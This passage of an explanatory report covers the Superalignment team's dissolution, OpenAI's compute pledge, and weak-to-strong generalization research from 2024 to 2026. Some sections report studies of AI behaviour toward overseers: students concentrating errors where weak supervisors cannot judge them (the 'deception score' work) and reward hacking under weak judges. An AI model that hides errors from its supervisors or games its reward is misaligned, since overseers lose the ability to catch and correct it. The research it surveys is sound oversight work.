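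Schulman held the post for less than three months. On August 5 he announced that he was joining Anthropic, where Leike had gone in May to start a new alignment team. Schulman said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He said he was not leaving because OpenAI lacked support for alignment research, and that its leaders had been committed to investing in it. This is the clearest statement in OpenAI's favor from someone who was leaving, and it directly contradicts Leike's account, though the two men may have been describing different periods. Within 13 months of the team's launch announcement, everyone OpenAI had named to lead the work had left.

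### The pledge of a fifth of OpenAI's computing power

Leike's complaint about computing power had extra force because OpenAI had publicly promised in July 2023 to spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date" on superintelligence alignment over four years. Leike wrote at the time that a fifth of the company's compute was "not a small amount," according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

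OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years, although many people understood this as a fifth of its computing power every year. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by that date, it had promised 20 units in total, or 5 a year if it spread them evenly. If it then secured another 900 units by mid-2027, those 20 units would be 2% of the total.

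The promise of compute also had no schedule. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of it in the fourth year. When the team closed, a little over ten months of the 48 had passed. By then, an even schedule would have delivered about a fifth of the promised compute, while a back-loaded one could have delivered almost nothing without breaking the promise.

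According to Kahn's sources, the team got its computing power through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and never received close to the amount pledged. Researchers at OpenAI could also request extra graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models, between budget rounds, but executives routinely turned down the team's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. One source said that the shortage had stopped the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas, though the team completed the December paper.

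The sources disagreed about when the shortage of computing power began. Five backed Leike and said that it got worse after the board crisis in November, while another said that the team had been short from the start. Sutskever's fall is a likely cause if the shortage grew after the crisis, but if it was there all along, he had been unable to get the team what the company had promised even as chief scientist and a board member.

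All of these details come from anonymous sources. Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI's exit agreements at the time let it take back the vested shares of former employees who criticized it. Altman said he had not known about that provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never used it. The sources may also have had grievances, because OpenAI had just closed their team. Leike, who spoke under his own name, confirmed that computing power had been short but gave no percentage. CTech's account of Sutskever's deposition has no figure either.

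On July 22, 2024, five US senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honor its commitment to devote 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research (U.S. Senate, 2024). They also asked what steps it was taking and, if it would not, what percentage it was devoting. They left out the words "secured to date" from OpenAI's commitment, and so asked about a much larger promise than OpenAI had made.

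Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered on July 31 that the company would uphold the commitment, NDTV reported. He described it as covering at least 20% of the computing resources OpenAI had secured as of July 2023, over several years. He said it had always applied to safety work throughout the company rather than to one team, but he did not say how much of the computing OpenAI had used so far. Altman wrote the next day that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company."

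OpenAI was partly right about this, because it had never promised the whole amount to Superalignment. In the original announcement, it called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute. But it had promised the whole amount for aligning superintelligence, and it described this effort as an addition to its existing work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT. If OpenAI can count safety work of every kind, it could meet the pledge largely with testing and filtering it would have done for its products anyway.

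The pledge's four years run until July 2027, so its wording does not support Kahn's conclusion that OpenAI never fulfilled it. A better-supported criticism is that OpenAI gave the team, which it had called its main bet, no plan for the computing power and, if the sources are right, far less than an even share of it. Outsiders cannot check progress on the pledge without knowing how much computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and how much it has since counted toward the pledge.

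### The last papers

At least three papers by the team's researchers came out after the team closed. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (June 2024), Gao and colleagues, including Sutskever, Leike and Jeffrey Wu, broke down GPT-4's activations into millions of features, some of which people could interpret.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (June 2024), McAleese and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4 to write critiques of computer code. They had people insert bugs into code and describe them, so that they could score the critic against known errors. On naturally occurring mistakes, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that did not exist, though people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone.

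In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (July 2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues had a large model, the prover, solve school mathematics problems while a much smaller one, the verifier, judged whether the solutions were right. They rewarded the prover in some rounds for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in others for wrong solutions that convinced it. The verifier trained on both kinds and became harder to fool. As training went on, people given little time also got better at judging the solutions the prover wrote when trying to be correct. Training the prover for correctness alone had made its solutions harder for them to check.

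None of these papers continued the weak-to-strong experiments. The sparse autoencoders were a tool for inspecting models, and the critics belong to scalable oversight. The prover-verifier game is closer because a small model judges a large one, but the researchers trained the verifier with correct answers and aimed to make the large model's work easier to check. They did not ask whether a student could outperform a supervisor whose labels were wrong. When the team's publications ended, the questions Burns and colleagues had left open in December were still open at OpenAI, including why reward modeling went so much worse than the language tasks.

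### Authors, staff and models

At least seven of the December paper's twelve authors had left OpenAI by the end of August 2024. The company had dismissed two, the two team leaders had left, and Fortune (2024) listed Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu among recent departures. The other five do not appear on that list, which is weak evidence that they stayed. The table marks anything without good evidence as unconfirmed, and an author marked "none confirmed" may still have published on the subject.

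| Author | By the end of August 2024 | Employer after 2024 | Later work on the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collin Burns | Left | Unconfirmed | Yes, with Anthropic researchers (2025) |
| Pavel Izmailov | Dismissed | Unconfirmed | None confirmed |
| Jan Hendrik Kirchner | Left | Unconfirmed | None confirmed |
| Bowen Baker | Not on Fortune's list | OpenAI | None confirmed |
| Leo Gao | Not on Fortune's list | OpenAI | None confirmed |
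| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Dismissed | His own investment firm | None confirmed |
| Yining Chen | Not on Fortune's list | Unconfirmed | None confirmed |
| Adrien Ecoffet | Not on Fortune's list | Unconfirmed | None confirmed |
| Manas Joglekar | Not on Fortune's list | Unconfirmed | None confirmed |
| Jan Leike | Resigned | Anthropic | Yes, at Anthropic (2025) |
| Ilya Sutskever | Resigned | Safe Superintelligence | None confirmed |
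| Jeffrey Wu | Left | Unconfirmed | None confirmed |

Burns and Leike both helped write *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a 2025 paper on bringing out what a model knows without outside labels. Baker and Gao published research at OpenAI in 2025 on supervising a capable system in a different way, by reading its written reasoning for signs of misbehavior.

The departures went beyond these authors. Kokotajlo, a former employee, estimated in August 2024 that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on AGI safety and that about 16 remained, he told Fortune. His figures cover more than the Superalignment team. Weak-to-strong generalization probably suffered more than the drop in headcount indicates, because Burns, who had originated the idea, was among those who left. The researchers who stayed could have continued the work, but they no longer had a team whose plan depended on it.

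Those who left OpenAI could no longer use the GPT-4 family of models from the December experiments, because OpenAI had released the code but not the models. Anyone who joined another leading company might be able to use its unreleased models, but university groups had to work with publicly downloadable ones.

Altman said in his August post that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, early access to its next model for evaluation. Testing a finished model is of little use for weak-to-strong research, which requires fine-tuning the strong model.

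## Independent tests and new methods, 2024 to 2026

When outside researchers repeated the December 2023 design on public models, a large model trained on a small model's labels again usually beat the small model. They found it much harder to improve on plain training. Many of the gains reported since then are about one point of accuracy, and the effect shrinks or reverses in conditions that human supervisors are likely to face.

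### Replication on open models

In 2024, EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to supervise Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was a performance gap between the two models to recover. EleutherAI decided when to stop training by checking the student against more of the supervisor's labels, so it did not need correct answers to choose the stopping point.

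The team then tried to beat plain training and mostly failed. The confidence loss, the most successful remedy in the December paper, did better on 16 of the 21 datasets, but an advantage like that would turn up by chance about 8% or 13% of the time, depending on the statistical test. EleutherAI also used the trained student to relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels, but two rounds of this brought no consistent gain. Simple classifiers fitted to the student's internal activations did even worse on many datasets, whether EleutherAI used them to make predictions, replace the weak labels or remove the 10% of examples where the classifiers and the supervisor disagreed most.

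EleutherAI suggested that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. This could be true even where the student fell short of the ceiling, because the ceiling model could have learned something new from its correct labels. The result is weaker evidence about pairs with a much larger gap in pretraining compute. The gap here was about 256-fold, by EleutherAI's rule of thumb that pretraining compute grows with the square of a model's size, while the widest gap in OpenAI's experiments was about ten million-fold. Burns and colleagues had also found the confidence loss useful mainly for their largest students.

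Later tests on open models have not shown a consistent benefit from the confidence loss. Lang, Huang and Li (2025) found that it did better than plain training on one of four datasets in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that it did worse in all five of their comparisons on Amazon product reviews in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*.

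The basic effect has held up better. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks, with supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion. Supervisors averaged 79.2%, students 82.5% and ceiling models 86.3%, so the students recovered a little under half of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. The students had averaged 75.1% before this training, so the weak labels improved them on average, whereas in OpenAI's chess results weak labels had made some students worse.

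In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested when the effect appears, using hundreds of snapshots of Pythia and OLMo, two families of models whose developers publish copies saved during pretraining. Students beat their supervisors only when built from later snapshots, and the transition was fairly sharp. Success also tracked how far the model had come to represent concepts as directions in its activations. This is good evidence for the elicitation account, since the architecture was the same throughout and only the amount of pretraining differed. It also means the method should not be expected to work where pretraining has left little to elicit.

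### Correct labels for easier problems

People can often label easy problems correctly even when they can't label hard ones. Easy-to-hard generalization uses only those easy labels and relies on the model to extend what it learned to hard problems. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by six human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, and by the model's own error. They adapted language models using only easy examples, by putting the examples in the prompt, fitting a linear classifier or doing light fine-tuning, and then tested the models on hard questions.

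Models trained on easy questions often did relatively well on hard ones, and some matched models trained on hard questions with correct answers. Hase and colleagues pointed out that hard examples cost more to label and contain more mistakes, so a developer may do better to collect easy ones even when hard ones are available.

This result is much more encouraging than OpenAI's chess result, where training on easy puzzles did not improve performance on hard ones. One plausible reason is that a harder school science question mostly requires another fact from the model's training data, while a harder chess puzzle requires a longer calculation. If so, the encouraging results involve a kind of difficulty that matters less for superhuman systems.

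*Easy-to-hard* training can also produce an evaluator instead of a problem solver. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trained an evaluator on either the steps or the outcomes of solutions to easy problems, then used it to score a model's attempts at harder ones. The scores can be used to pick the best of several attempts, or as the reward in further training. People don't have to label hard problems, but they still have to know which problems are easy enough to label reliably, and the evaluator has to stay accurate on harder ones.

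### Debates that improve the labels

Lang and colleagues tried one of the combinations with scalable oversight that researchers had proposed in December 2023. They used debate between copies of the strong model to make a better weak supervisor. An earlier paper, *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), had shown a weak model the closing arguments of a debate before it labeled science questions. Lang and colleagues also trained the weak model on debates:

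1. Two copies of Qwen-14B receive a question and a proposed answer. One has to argue that the answer is correct and the other that it is incorrect, over three turns.
2. The experimenters attach the transcript to the question and fine-tune the smaller Qwen-7B on the result, with correct labels. They do this four times, with a new set of debates each time.
3. The four weak models label the remaining questions, and the experimenters average their probabilities.
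4. Another copy of Qwen-14B trains on the averages.

On SciQ, a set of science questions, accuracy rose from 91.5% with plain training to 92.6%, against a ceiling of 93.4%. On two reading datasets it rose by 0.7 and 0.6 points. Most of the gain on SciQ came from combining different debates. The student reached only 91.7% with one weak model instead of four, and 91.8% with four weak models that shared the same debates. Lang and colleagues did not compare this with four weak models that had seen no debate, which would have shown how much the arguments themselves contributed.

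They also tested kinds of argument that take less compute. Having a single copy of the model argue for a randomly chosen answer, or against the weak model's answer, gave about the same accuracy as plain training. Debates longer than three turns gave worse results because Qwen-14B failed to follow its own transcripts.

Stronger models have since made tests of debate fairer. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied code and logic problems, with pairs such as Claude Opus 4.6 as debater and Opus 4.5 as judge, or Gemini 3.1 Pro as debater and Gemini 3 Flash as judge. Debate beat their baselines only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

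*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) might seem to conflict with that, because it found that extra rounds of debate helped more when the judge was weaker. The experiment used a judge's verdicts as the reward for training a stronger model. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge's verdicts stayed accurate longest when the first debater could answer the opponent's reply, less long when the opponent replied but the first debater could not answer, and least long when there was no opponent. The trained model's accuracy followed the same order. When the judge was at full strength, letting the first debater answer the reply made no difference.

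The two results are consistent if debate helps judges that are able to follow an argument but not to solve the problem alone. The handicapped judge was still a capable model underneath. The important open question is how much more capable than the judge the debaters can be before debate stops working.

### Iterative label refinement

Most of these methods treat the supervisor's labels as fixed once training begins. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) lets the student propose corrections. It also moves from yes-or-no questions to written answers: solutions to school mathematics problems, database queries, and responses to instructions, some of them unsafe.

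They first reproduced the two stages of normal assistant training, with a small model in place of people. In the first stage, the small model wrote example answers and a larger model learned to imitate them. The larger model beat its supervisor on every task. In the second, the small model compared pairs of answers, and the larger model trained on its choices through direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of RLHF that needs no separate reward model. This second stage improved the larger model little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse.

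Ye and colleagues traced the failure to DPO's penalty for moving far from the starting model. With a small penalty, the student learned to exploit mistakes in the comparisons, but a large one kept it from moving far enough to unlearn the errors it had copied from the example answers. A small penalty worked well when the comparisons were perfect, so unreliable comparisons caused the dilemma.

Iterative label refinement uses the same comparisons to repair the example answers:

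1. Split the example answers in half and train one copy of the strong model on each half.
2. Have each copy write new answers for the half it has not seen. On questions it trained on, it would tend to repeat the mistakes it had memorized.
3. Ask the weak supervisor whether it prefers the old answer or the new one.
4. Replace the old answer where the new one wins, starting with the most confident choices and changing at most 15% of the dataset.
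5. Train a fresh strong model on the revised dataset, and repeat.

The supervisor only has to be right somewhat more often than wrong. Suppose 30 new answers would fix an error and 30 would introduce one. A supervisor that chooses correctly 60% of the time accepts 18 of the fixes and 12 of the new errors, for a net gain of six correct answers. The next model starts again from the pretrained one, so it can also change a great deal without inheriting its predecessor's tendencies.

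Label refinement beat DPO in all four simulated settings. On the mathematics problems, it helped a 70-billion-parameter student more than a 7-billion-parameter one. Replacing answers without the supervisor's comparisons made the models worse over time, so even unreliable comparisons helped.

Ye and colleagues then replaced the small model with paid workers under time limits. The workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 example answers, and 30 seconds to a minute to compare two answers. One worker, asked to explain a "random forest", described an unmapped wood instead of the machine learning method. The model trained on these answers described the method correctly, and another worker chose its version. Over two rounds, label refinement again improved the model more than DPO did. More than 20% of the time, workers preferred the model's answer to the human one with at least moderate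 confidence, though less often in the second round.

The human study is valuable because so little of this research involves human supervisors, but it is an easier test than it looks. Its results most resembled simulations with unreliable example answers and reliable comparisons, which suggests that the workers could still tell good answers from bad ones when working quickly. Ye and colleagues also tested only DPO, and RLHF with a separate reward model might behave differently.

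### Choosing labels and teaching reasoning

Researchers can discard doubtful labels instead of repairing them, but the supervisor makes most of its mistakes on hard questions, so a strict filter leaves the student with easy ones. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) addresses this in two stages, first improving the labels and then the questions. In tests with three model families on two mathematics benchmarks, some students recovered the entire performance gap.

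Work in 2026 has applied the selection of weak labels to narrower subjects. *DC-W2S* (2026) addresses biological reasoning, where experts are expensive and a model's argument can go wrong at any step. Its method picks the more reliable and informative weak labels from a noisy set and uses them to train a reward model that scores individual steps.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph problems. The training reward rose slowly for a long time in the runs that generalized, but rose quickly and then leveled off in those that did not. The models that failed to generalize were reaching correct answers through reasoning steps that did not support them, which the researchers interpret as memorization.

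Their remedy was to fine-tune the model on written-out reasoning before reinforcement learning. This made the later training generalize under all three kinds of weak supervision they tried, and further pretraining strengthened the effect. Fine-tuning on the same questions without the reasoning did not work. How quickly the training reward levels off may also serve as a warning sign, and developers can measure it without an answer key, which most measurements in this field require.

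### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

In the original design, the supervisor labels the same kind of questions it trained on. But a human supervising a more capable system would often be judging something new. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who knows one type of scanner and has to read images from another.

In one study, a supervisor trained on ordinary photographs labeled photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. A student trained on those labels did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19. On satellite images from a different period, the supervisor scored 26.2% and the student 25.7%, although correct labels would have brought the student to 59.7%. Students still did slightly better than their supervisors on wildlife photographs from new camera locations and medical images from new hospitals.

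Several supervisors trained on the same data differed much more from one another on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, which made it useful to identify the more reliable ones. Jeon and colleagues' method, RAVEN, does this in two stages. In the first, the student learns only from examples on which all the supervisors agree, with the supervisors weighted equally. In the second, training uses all the examples and alternates between updating the student and updating the supervisors' weights. Without the first stage, training could give the most weight to whichever supervisor shared the student's initial mistakes.

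Across the three image tasks, plain training averaged 46.8%. Giving three supervisors equal weight raised this to 49.7%, and RAVEN reached 51.5%, so more than half of RAVEN's gain came simply from using three supervisors. The student usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor, though it never saw a correct label. This could be useful for weighing human experts against each other, but the supervisors here differed mainly in their random starting points. Human experts often share training and assumptions, and when they all agree on a wrong answer, RAVEN treats it as an easy example.

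Reward models, which did worst in the original experiments, can have the same problem when preferences change. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) describes cases in which a weakly supervised reward model improves on the preferences it was trained on but not on others.

### Supervisors and students that make the same mistakes

Goel and colleagues asked whether a student gains less from a supervisor that resembles it. They needed a measure of resemblance that did not simply reflect accuracy, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

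$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

They calculate the observed agreement from the probabilities both models give to each possible answer. A value of 0 means the two agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and a value of 1 means complete agreement.

The more similar the supervisor and the untrained student were, the less the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. Part of this arises because similar models also tend to be close in accuracy. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation weakened to −0.35. Similarity would account for about 72% of the variation in gains before that control, and about 12% of the remaining variation after it. The evidence is correlational because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its ability.

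Goel and colleagues also found that the students correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right, which fits elicitation. The students also correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong. The researchers attribute this to knowledge passing from supervisor to student. That must explain some of these correct answers, but others were probably luck, because two training runs of the same model will differ on borderline questions anyway.

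The finding matters because language models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Goel and colleagues found this pattern across 130 models, even between models from different developers. If this continues, using one model to supervise another will bring smaller gains, and a panel of AI supervisors will offer less protection than its size suggests. These experiments don't show whether human supervisors are different enough from models to avoid this problem, or whether models trained on human writing share human supervisors' blind spots.

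### Mistakes where the supervisor cannot see

A student could also outperform its supervisor on average but make most of its errors on questions the supervisor cannot judge. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, tested for this in models trained toward two goals at once. A weak model taught a stronger one to prefer harmless responses. In one version, the training objective also rewarded the student for leaning toward the harmful response. In another, the student trained at the same time on separate examples of helpfulness, which sometimes conflicts with harmlessness.

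The second goal made the student get some questions wrong that it would otherwise have got right. Yang and colleagues defined the deception score as the share of these new errors that were on questions the strong model knew the answer to and the weak model did not. They treated a model as knowing an answer if, after training on correct labels, it gave that answer a probability of at least 0.75.

In the reward modeling experiments, scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some passed 0.5. They rose as the student became more capable relative to its supervisor. The region also grows with the student's knowledge, but the scores grew faster. Training only on labels that were both correct and confident did not help. Placing a model of intermediate size between the supervisor and the student lowered the scores without removing the problem.

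"Deception" is a strong word for this. Yang and colleagues suggest that stronger students may detect and exploit gaps in their supervisor's knowledge, but a simpler mechanism would produce much the same pattern. Where the supervisor is unsure or mistaken, its labels provide only a weak training signal toward the right answer, so any competing goal overrides that signal there first.

In the version that rewards harmful answers, the formula practically guarantees it. Let *w* be the probability that the weak label gives to the correct answer. Yang and colleagues give the harmful term half the weight of the label, and it applies only while the student's own probability is below 0.5. On a single question, a student in that range is at rest when its probability *p* satisfies

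$$(p - w) + 0.5\,p = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad p = \frac{w}{1.5}$$

This resting point is below 0.5 only if *w* is below 0.75, so a student can settle on the harmful answer only where the supervisor's confidence is under 0.75. The same cutoff defines what the supervisor does not know. The calculation ignores how training on one question affects others. It also does not cover the version with helpfulness examples, where only the more general argument about weak pull applies.

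Errors that collect where the supervisor cannot see them are the hardest for a developer to correct, whether or not the model put them there deliberately. But the experiment gives little reason to think that students of this size model their supervisors and plan around them. Yang and colleagues ran a further test with no conflicting goal and acknowledged that they could not distinguish active deception from the effect of wrong labels.

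### How much of the reported gain is real

Many of these methods look better when measured by performance gap recovered (PGR) than by accuracy. The table shows four results, with PGR for plain training and then for the new method in the last column.

| Method and test | Supervisor | Plain training | New method | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate ensemble, science questions (Lang and colleagues) | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 44% → 77% |
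| Debate ensemble, human preferences (Lang and colleagues) | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 35% → 70% |
| RAVEN, Amazon reviews (Jeon and colleagues) | 66.3% | 67.7% | 70.2% | 70.8% | 30% → 86% |
| RAVEN, wildlife photographs (Jeon and colleagues) | 43.8% | 46.8% | 52.8% | 94.8% | 4% → 16% |

The largest improvement in accuracy, six points on the wildlife photographs, has the lowest PGR, while the smallest, 0.7 points on human preferences, doubles PGR to 70%. The second result means almost nothing, because the task has two equally common answers, so guessing scores 50%, and even the ceiling model reached only 50.8%. No model in that row had learned to predict the preferences, so the method recovered 70% of a gap between models that all performed at about chance.

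Reporting improvements in PGR as percentages exaggerates them further. Jeon and colleagues report that RAVEN improves PGR on images by 55% over the next best ensemble, which corresponds to 1.8 points of accuracy. On Amazon reviews, one pair of models had a gap of under two points, so a method they compared had a PGR of −263% when its student scored 4.5 points below the supervisor.

The gap between supervisor and student is often narrow because of the models chosen. Lang and colleagues' student had only twice as many parameters as its supervisor, and *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* includes a pair in which both models have 7 billion parameters. Other studies use wider gaps, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in which GPT-2 supervises a model with 14 billion parameters. Close pairs are inexpensive and convenient, and they may be unavoidable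 for debate because a very small model cannot follow the arguments. But they provide the least evidence about the case that motivated the research, in which the student is far more capable than its supervisor.

Small tests add noise, which *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* checks by comparing scores on 500 mathematics problems with scores on 5,000. The supervisor's score fell from 11.4% on the smaller set to 9.3% on the larger one, while the ceiling rose from 19.6% to 20.1%, widening the gap from 8.2 points to 10.8. The method still worked on the larger set, with a slightly lower PGR.

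PGR also depends on the choice of ceiling. Goel and colleagues note that a supervisor sometimes knows things the ceiling model does not. A student that combined everything either model gets right would average 89.2%, compared with 86.3% for the original ceiling. Measured against this higher ceiling, the share of the gap that their students recovered falls from about 46% to 33%. No student could reach the higher ceiling, however, because it could not know which model to believe on each question. The choice of starting point can inflate PGR. Lang and colleagues measure it from a supervisor that has seen no debates, so their figure includes any improvement in the supervisor as well as what the student adds.

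Tuning against correct answers is harder to detect. Lang and colleagues mostly kept OpenAI's default settings, which limits how much of this tuning they could have done. However, they used four weak models and three debate turns, the settings that gave the best or nearly the best test accuracy in their own comparisons. They say they chose three turns so that each side could criticize the other, but when the whole effect is about one point, a few favorable choices could account for a noticeable part of it. EleutherAI's practice of using weak labels to decide when to stop training is safer.

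The most awkward baseline is a strong model trained directly on the supervisor's correct labels, which *Discrepancies are Virtue* uses in its outperforming ratio. In the standard design, those labels cover half of the data, so this model should score about as well as the ceiling model, which learns from correct labels for the other half. Nearly every student with a PGR below 100% would score lower than this baseline. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) treats the choice between a few good labels and many weak ones as a question of budget.

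Defenders of the design can fairly answer that the small model stands in for a person, whose judgment does not come from a set of correct labels that could be used to train the strong model instead. That answer works for problems where no correct labels exist. Where some do, as in biology or medicine, anyone proposing a weak supervisor should first show that it works better than training the strong model on those labels.

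## Theories of why a student can outperform its teacher, 2024 to 2026

Starting in May 2024, university researchers worked out conditions under which a student is guaranteed to outperform its supervisor, which theorists usually call the teacher. Most of their proofs concern models far simpler than a language model, so the researchers did not need access to GPT-4. The synthetic experiments in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) ran on a laptop in under two hours. The proofs differ mainly in what stops the student from copying the teacher's mistakes.

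### The disagreement bound

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur studied tasks where the answer is a number, such as an essay grade. In their model, pretraining gives the student a representation, which turns each input into a list of useful numbers. Fine-tuning only sets how the student combines those numbers. A weak teacher has a poorer representation, so some of its mistakes may be impossible to express as a combination of the student's numbers.

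Let *t* be the function that gives the true answers, *w* the teacher's labels and *s* the trained student. The distance between two functions is their average squared difference over all inputs:

$$D(f,g) = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]$$

The result assumes that the student is the closest function to *w* within some set of functions. The set must contain the truth, *t*, and be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set.

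1. Start at *s* and move a small fraction λ of the way toward *t*. Convexity keeps the new function inside the set, so it cannot be closer to *w* than *s* is.
2. Its distance from *w* is D(*w*,*s*) − 2λ𝔼[(*w*−*s*)(*t*−*s*)] + λ²D(*s*,*t*). This can't be less than D(*w*,*s*) for any λ, however small, so 𝔼[(*w*−*s*)(*t*−*s*)] must be zero or negative.
3. Write *w* − *t* as (*w* − *s*) − (*t* − *s*) and square it. The teacher's error is then D(*w*,*s*) + D(*s*,*t*) − 2𝔼[(*w*−*s*)(*t*−*s*)]. By step 2, the last term adds zero or more.

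Rearranging gives the disagreement bound:

$$D(s,t) \le D(w,t) - D(s,w)$$

The student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the student's disagreement with the teacher. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. The bound follows from Pythagoras's theorem, because the three functions form a triangle whose angle at *s* is at least a right angle. If the set contains every linear combination of the student's features, the angle is exactly a right angle and the student's error in this example is exactly 0.20. This explains why the gain almost equaled the disagreement in Charikar and colleagues' synthetic experiments, which used linear functions.

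Measuring disagreement between a student and its teacher does not require correct answers, so a developer could measure it on a task nobody can check. If the disagreement was 0.10 and the developer knew that the assumptions held, they could conclude that the student's error was at least 0.10 lower than the teacher's. Performance gap recovered can't be computed on such a task.

### How the assumptions fail

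If the teacher's labels are perfect but the student cannot represent them, the teacher's error is 0 and any disagreement, say 0.10, is entirely the student's own error. Charikar and colleagues produced this case by swapping their strong and weak models, and the disagreement then measured how much accuracy the student lost. Their bound includes an extra term proportional to √ε when the best function available to the student is a distance ε from the truth. Even if ε is only 0.01, √ε is 0.1, which could cancel the whole gain in the example.

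When the set of functions a student can learn is not convex, the student can disagree with its teacher in the wrong direction. For example, if the true answer to a single question is 0, the teacher answers 1, and the student can only answer 0 or 1.9, the student picks 1.9 because it is closer to the teacher's answer. The student's squared error is then 3.61, compared with the teacher's 1, whereas under convexity the bound would have limited it to at most 0.19. Fine-tuning a whole neural network also searches a nonconvex set. However, Charikar and colleagues tried three simple nonconvex sets and still found that the student's gain over its teacher tracked their disagreement, so nonconvexity may matter less in practice than in this example.

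The original proof also does not cover classification, which includes most of the language tasks in this field. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the proof to classifiers trained with cross-entropy. It also relaxes the convexity assumption by letting the student be a weighted average of *k* strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks as *k* grows.

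A real student sees a limited number of weak labels, which adds an error term that shrinks only with the fourth root of that number, so halving the term takes sixteen times as many labels. Charikar and colleagues tested one student model with eight teachers on a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fat. In all eight pairs, the student's error exceeded the simple bound, which is the teacher's error minus the disagreement between student and teacher. For the best pair, the bound was 0.90 and the student's error was 1.07. On another molecular dataset, the calculated bound was sometimes negative, although a squared error cannot be negative.

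The calculation was better at ranking teachers. Choosing the teacher with the lowest value of error minus disagreement produced the best student on two of three molecular datasets. On the third, it produced a student with an error of 5.00, when another teacher would have produced one with an error of 3.84. Applying this rule requires an answer key to calculate each teacher's true error.

Even when every assumption holds, the bound guarantees no gain if the student can copy its teacher perfectly, because their disagreement is then zero. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) warns that a very capable student may reduce the disagreement too much, which would also reduce the gain. A larger model usually has both a better representation and more capacity to copy its teacher, and the bound doesn't determine which effect is larger.

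The most important assumption for safety is that the student is the closest available function to the teacher's labels. Without this assumption, a teacher error of 0.30 and a disagreement of 0.10 are compatible with any student error from about 0.05 to 0.75. Those limits come from subtracting and adding the square roots of the two numbers, then squaring the results. Disagreement therefore suggests that the student has improved on its teacher only when training has brought the student as close to the labels as it can get.

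### Correcting labels and filling in gaps

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan instead looked to the data for an explanation in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). (Hunter Lang is not the Lang of the debate experiments.) Their teacher can decline to label an example, so they had to explain both why the student corrects some wrong labels and why it does well on examples the teacher did not label.

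The running example is a crude rule for labeling film reviews. It labels reviews containing "incredible" as positive and those containing "horrible" as negative, and leaves the rest unlabeled. Here is how it would label six invented reviews.

| Review | Rule's label | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Incredible ending. I cried and loved it. | Positive | Positive |
| 2. I loved that incredible ending and wept. | Positive | Positive |
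| 3. I cried horrible, ugly tears at the ending. Loved it. | Negative | Positive |
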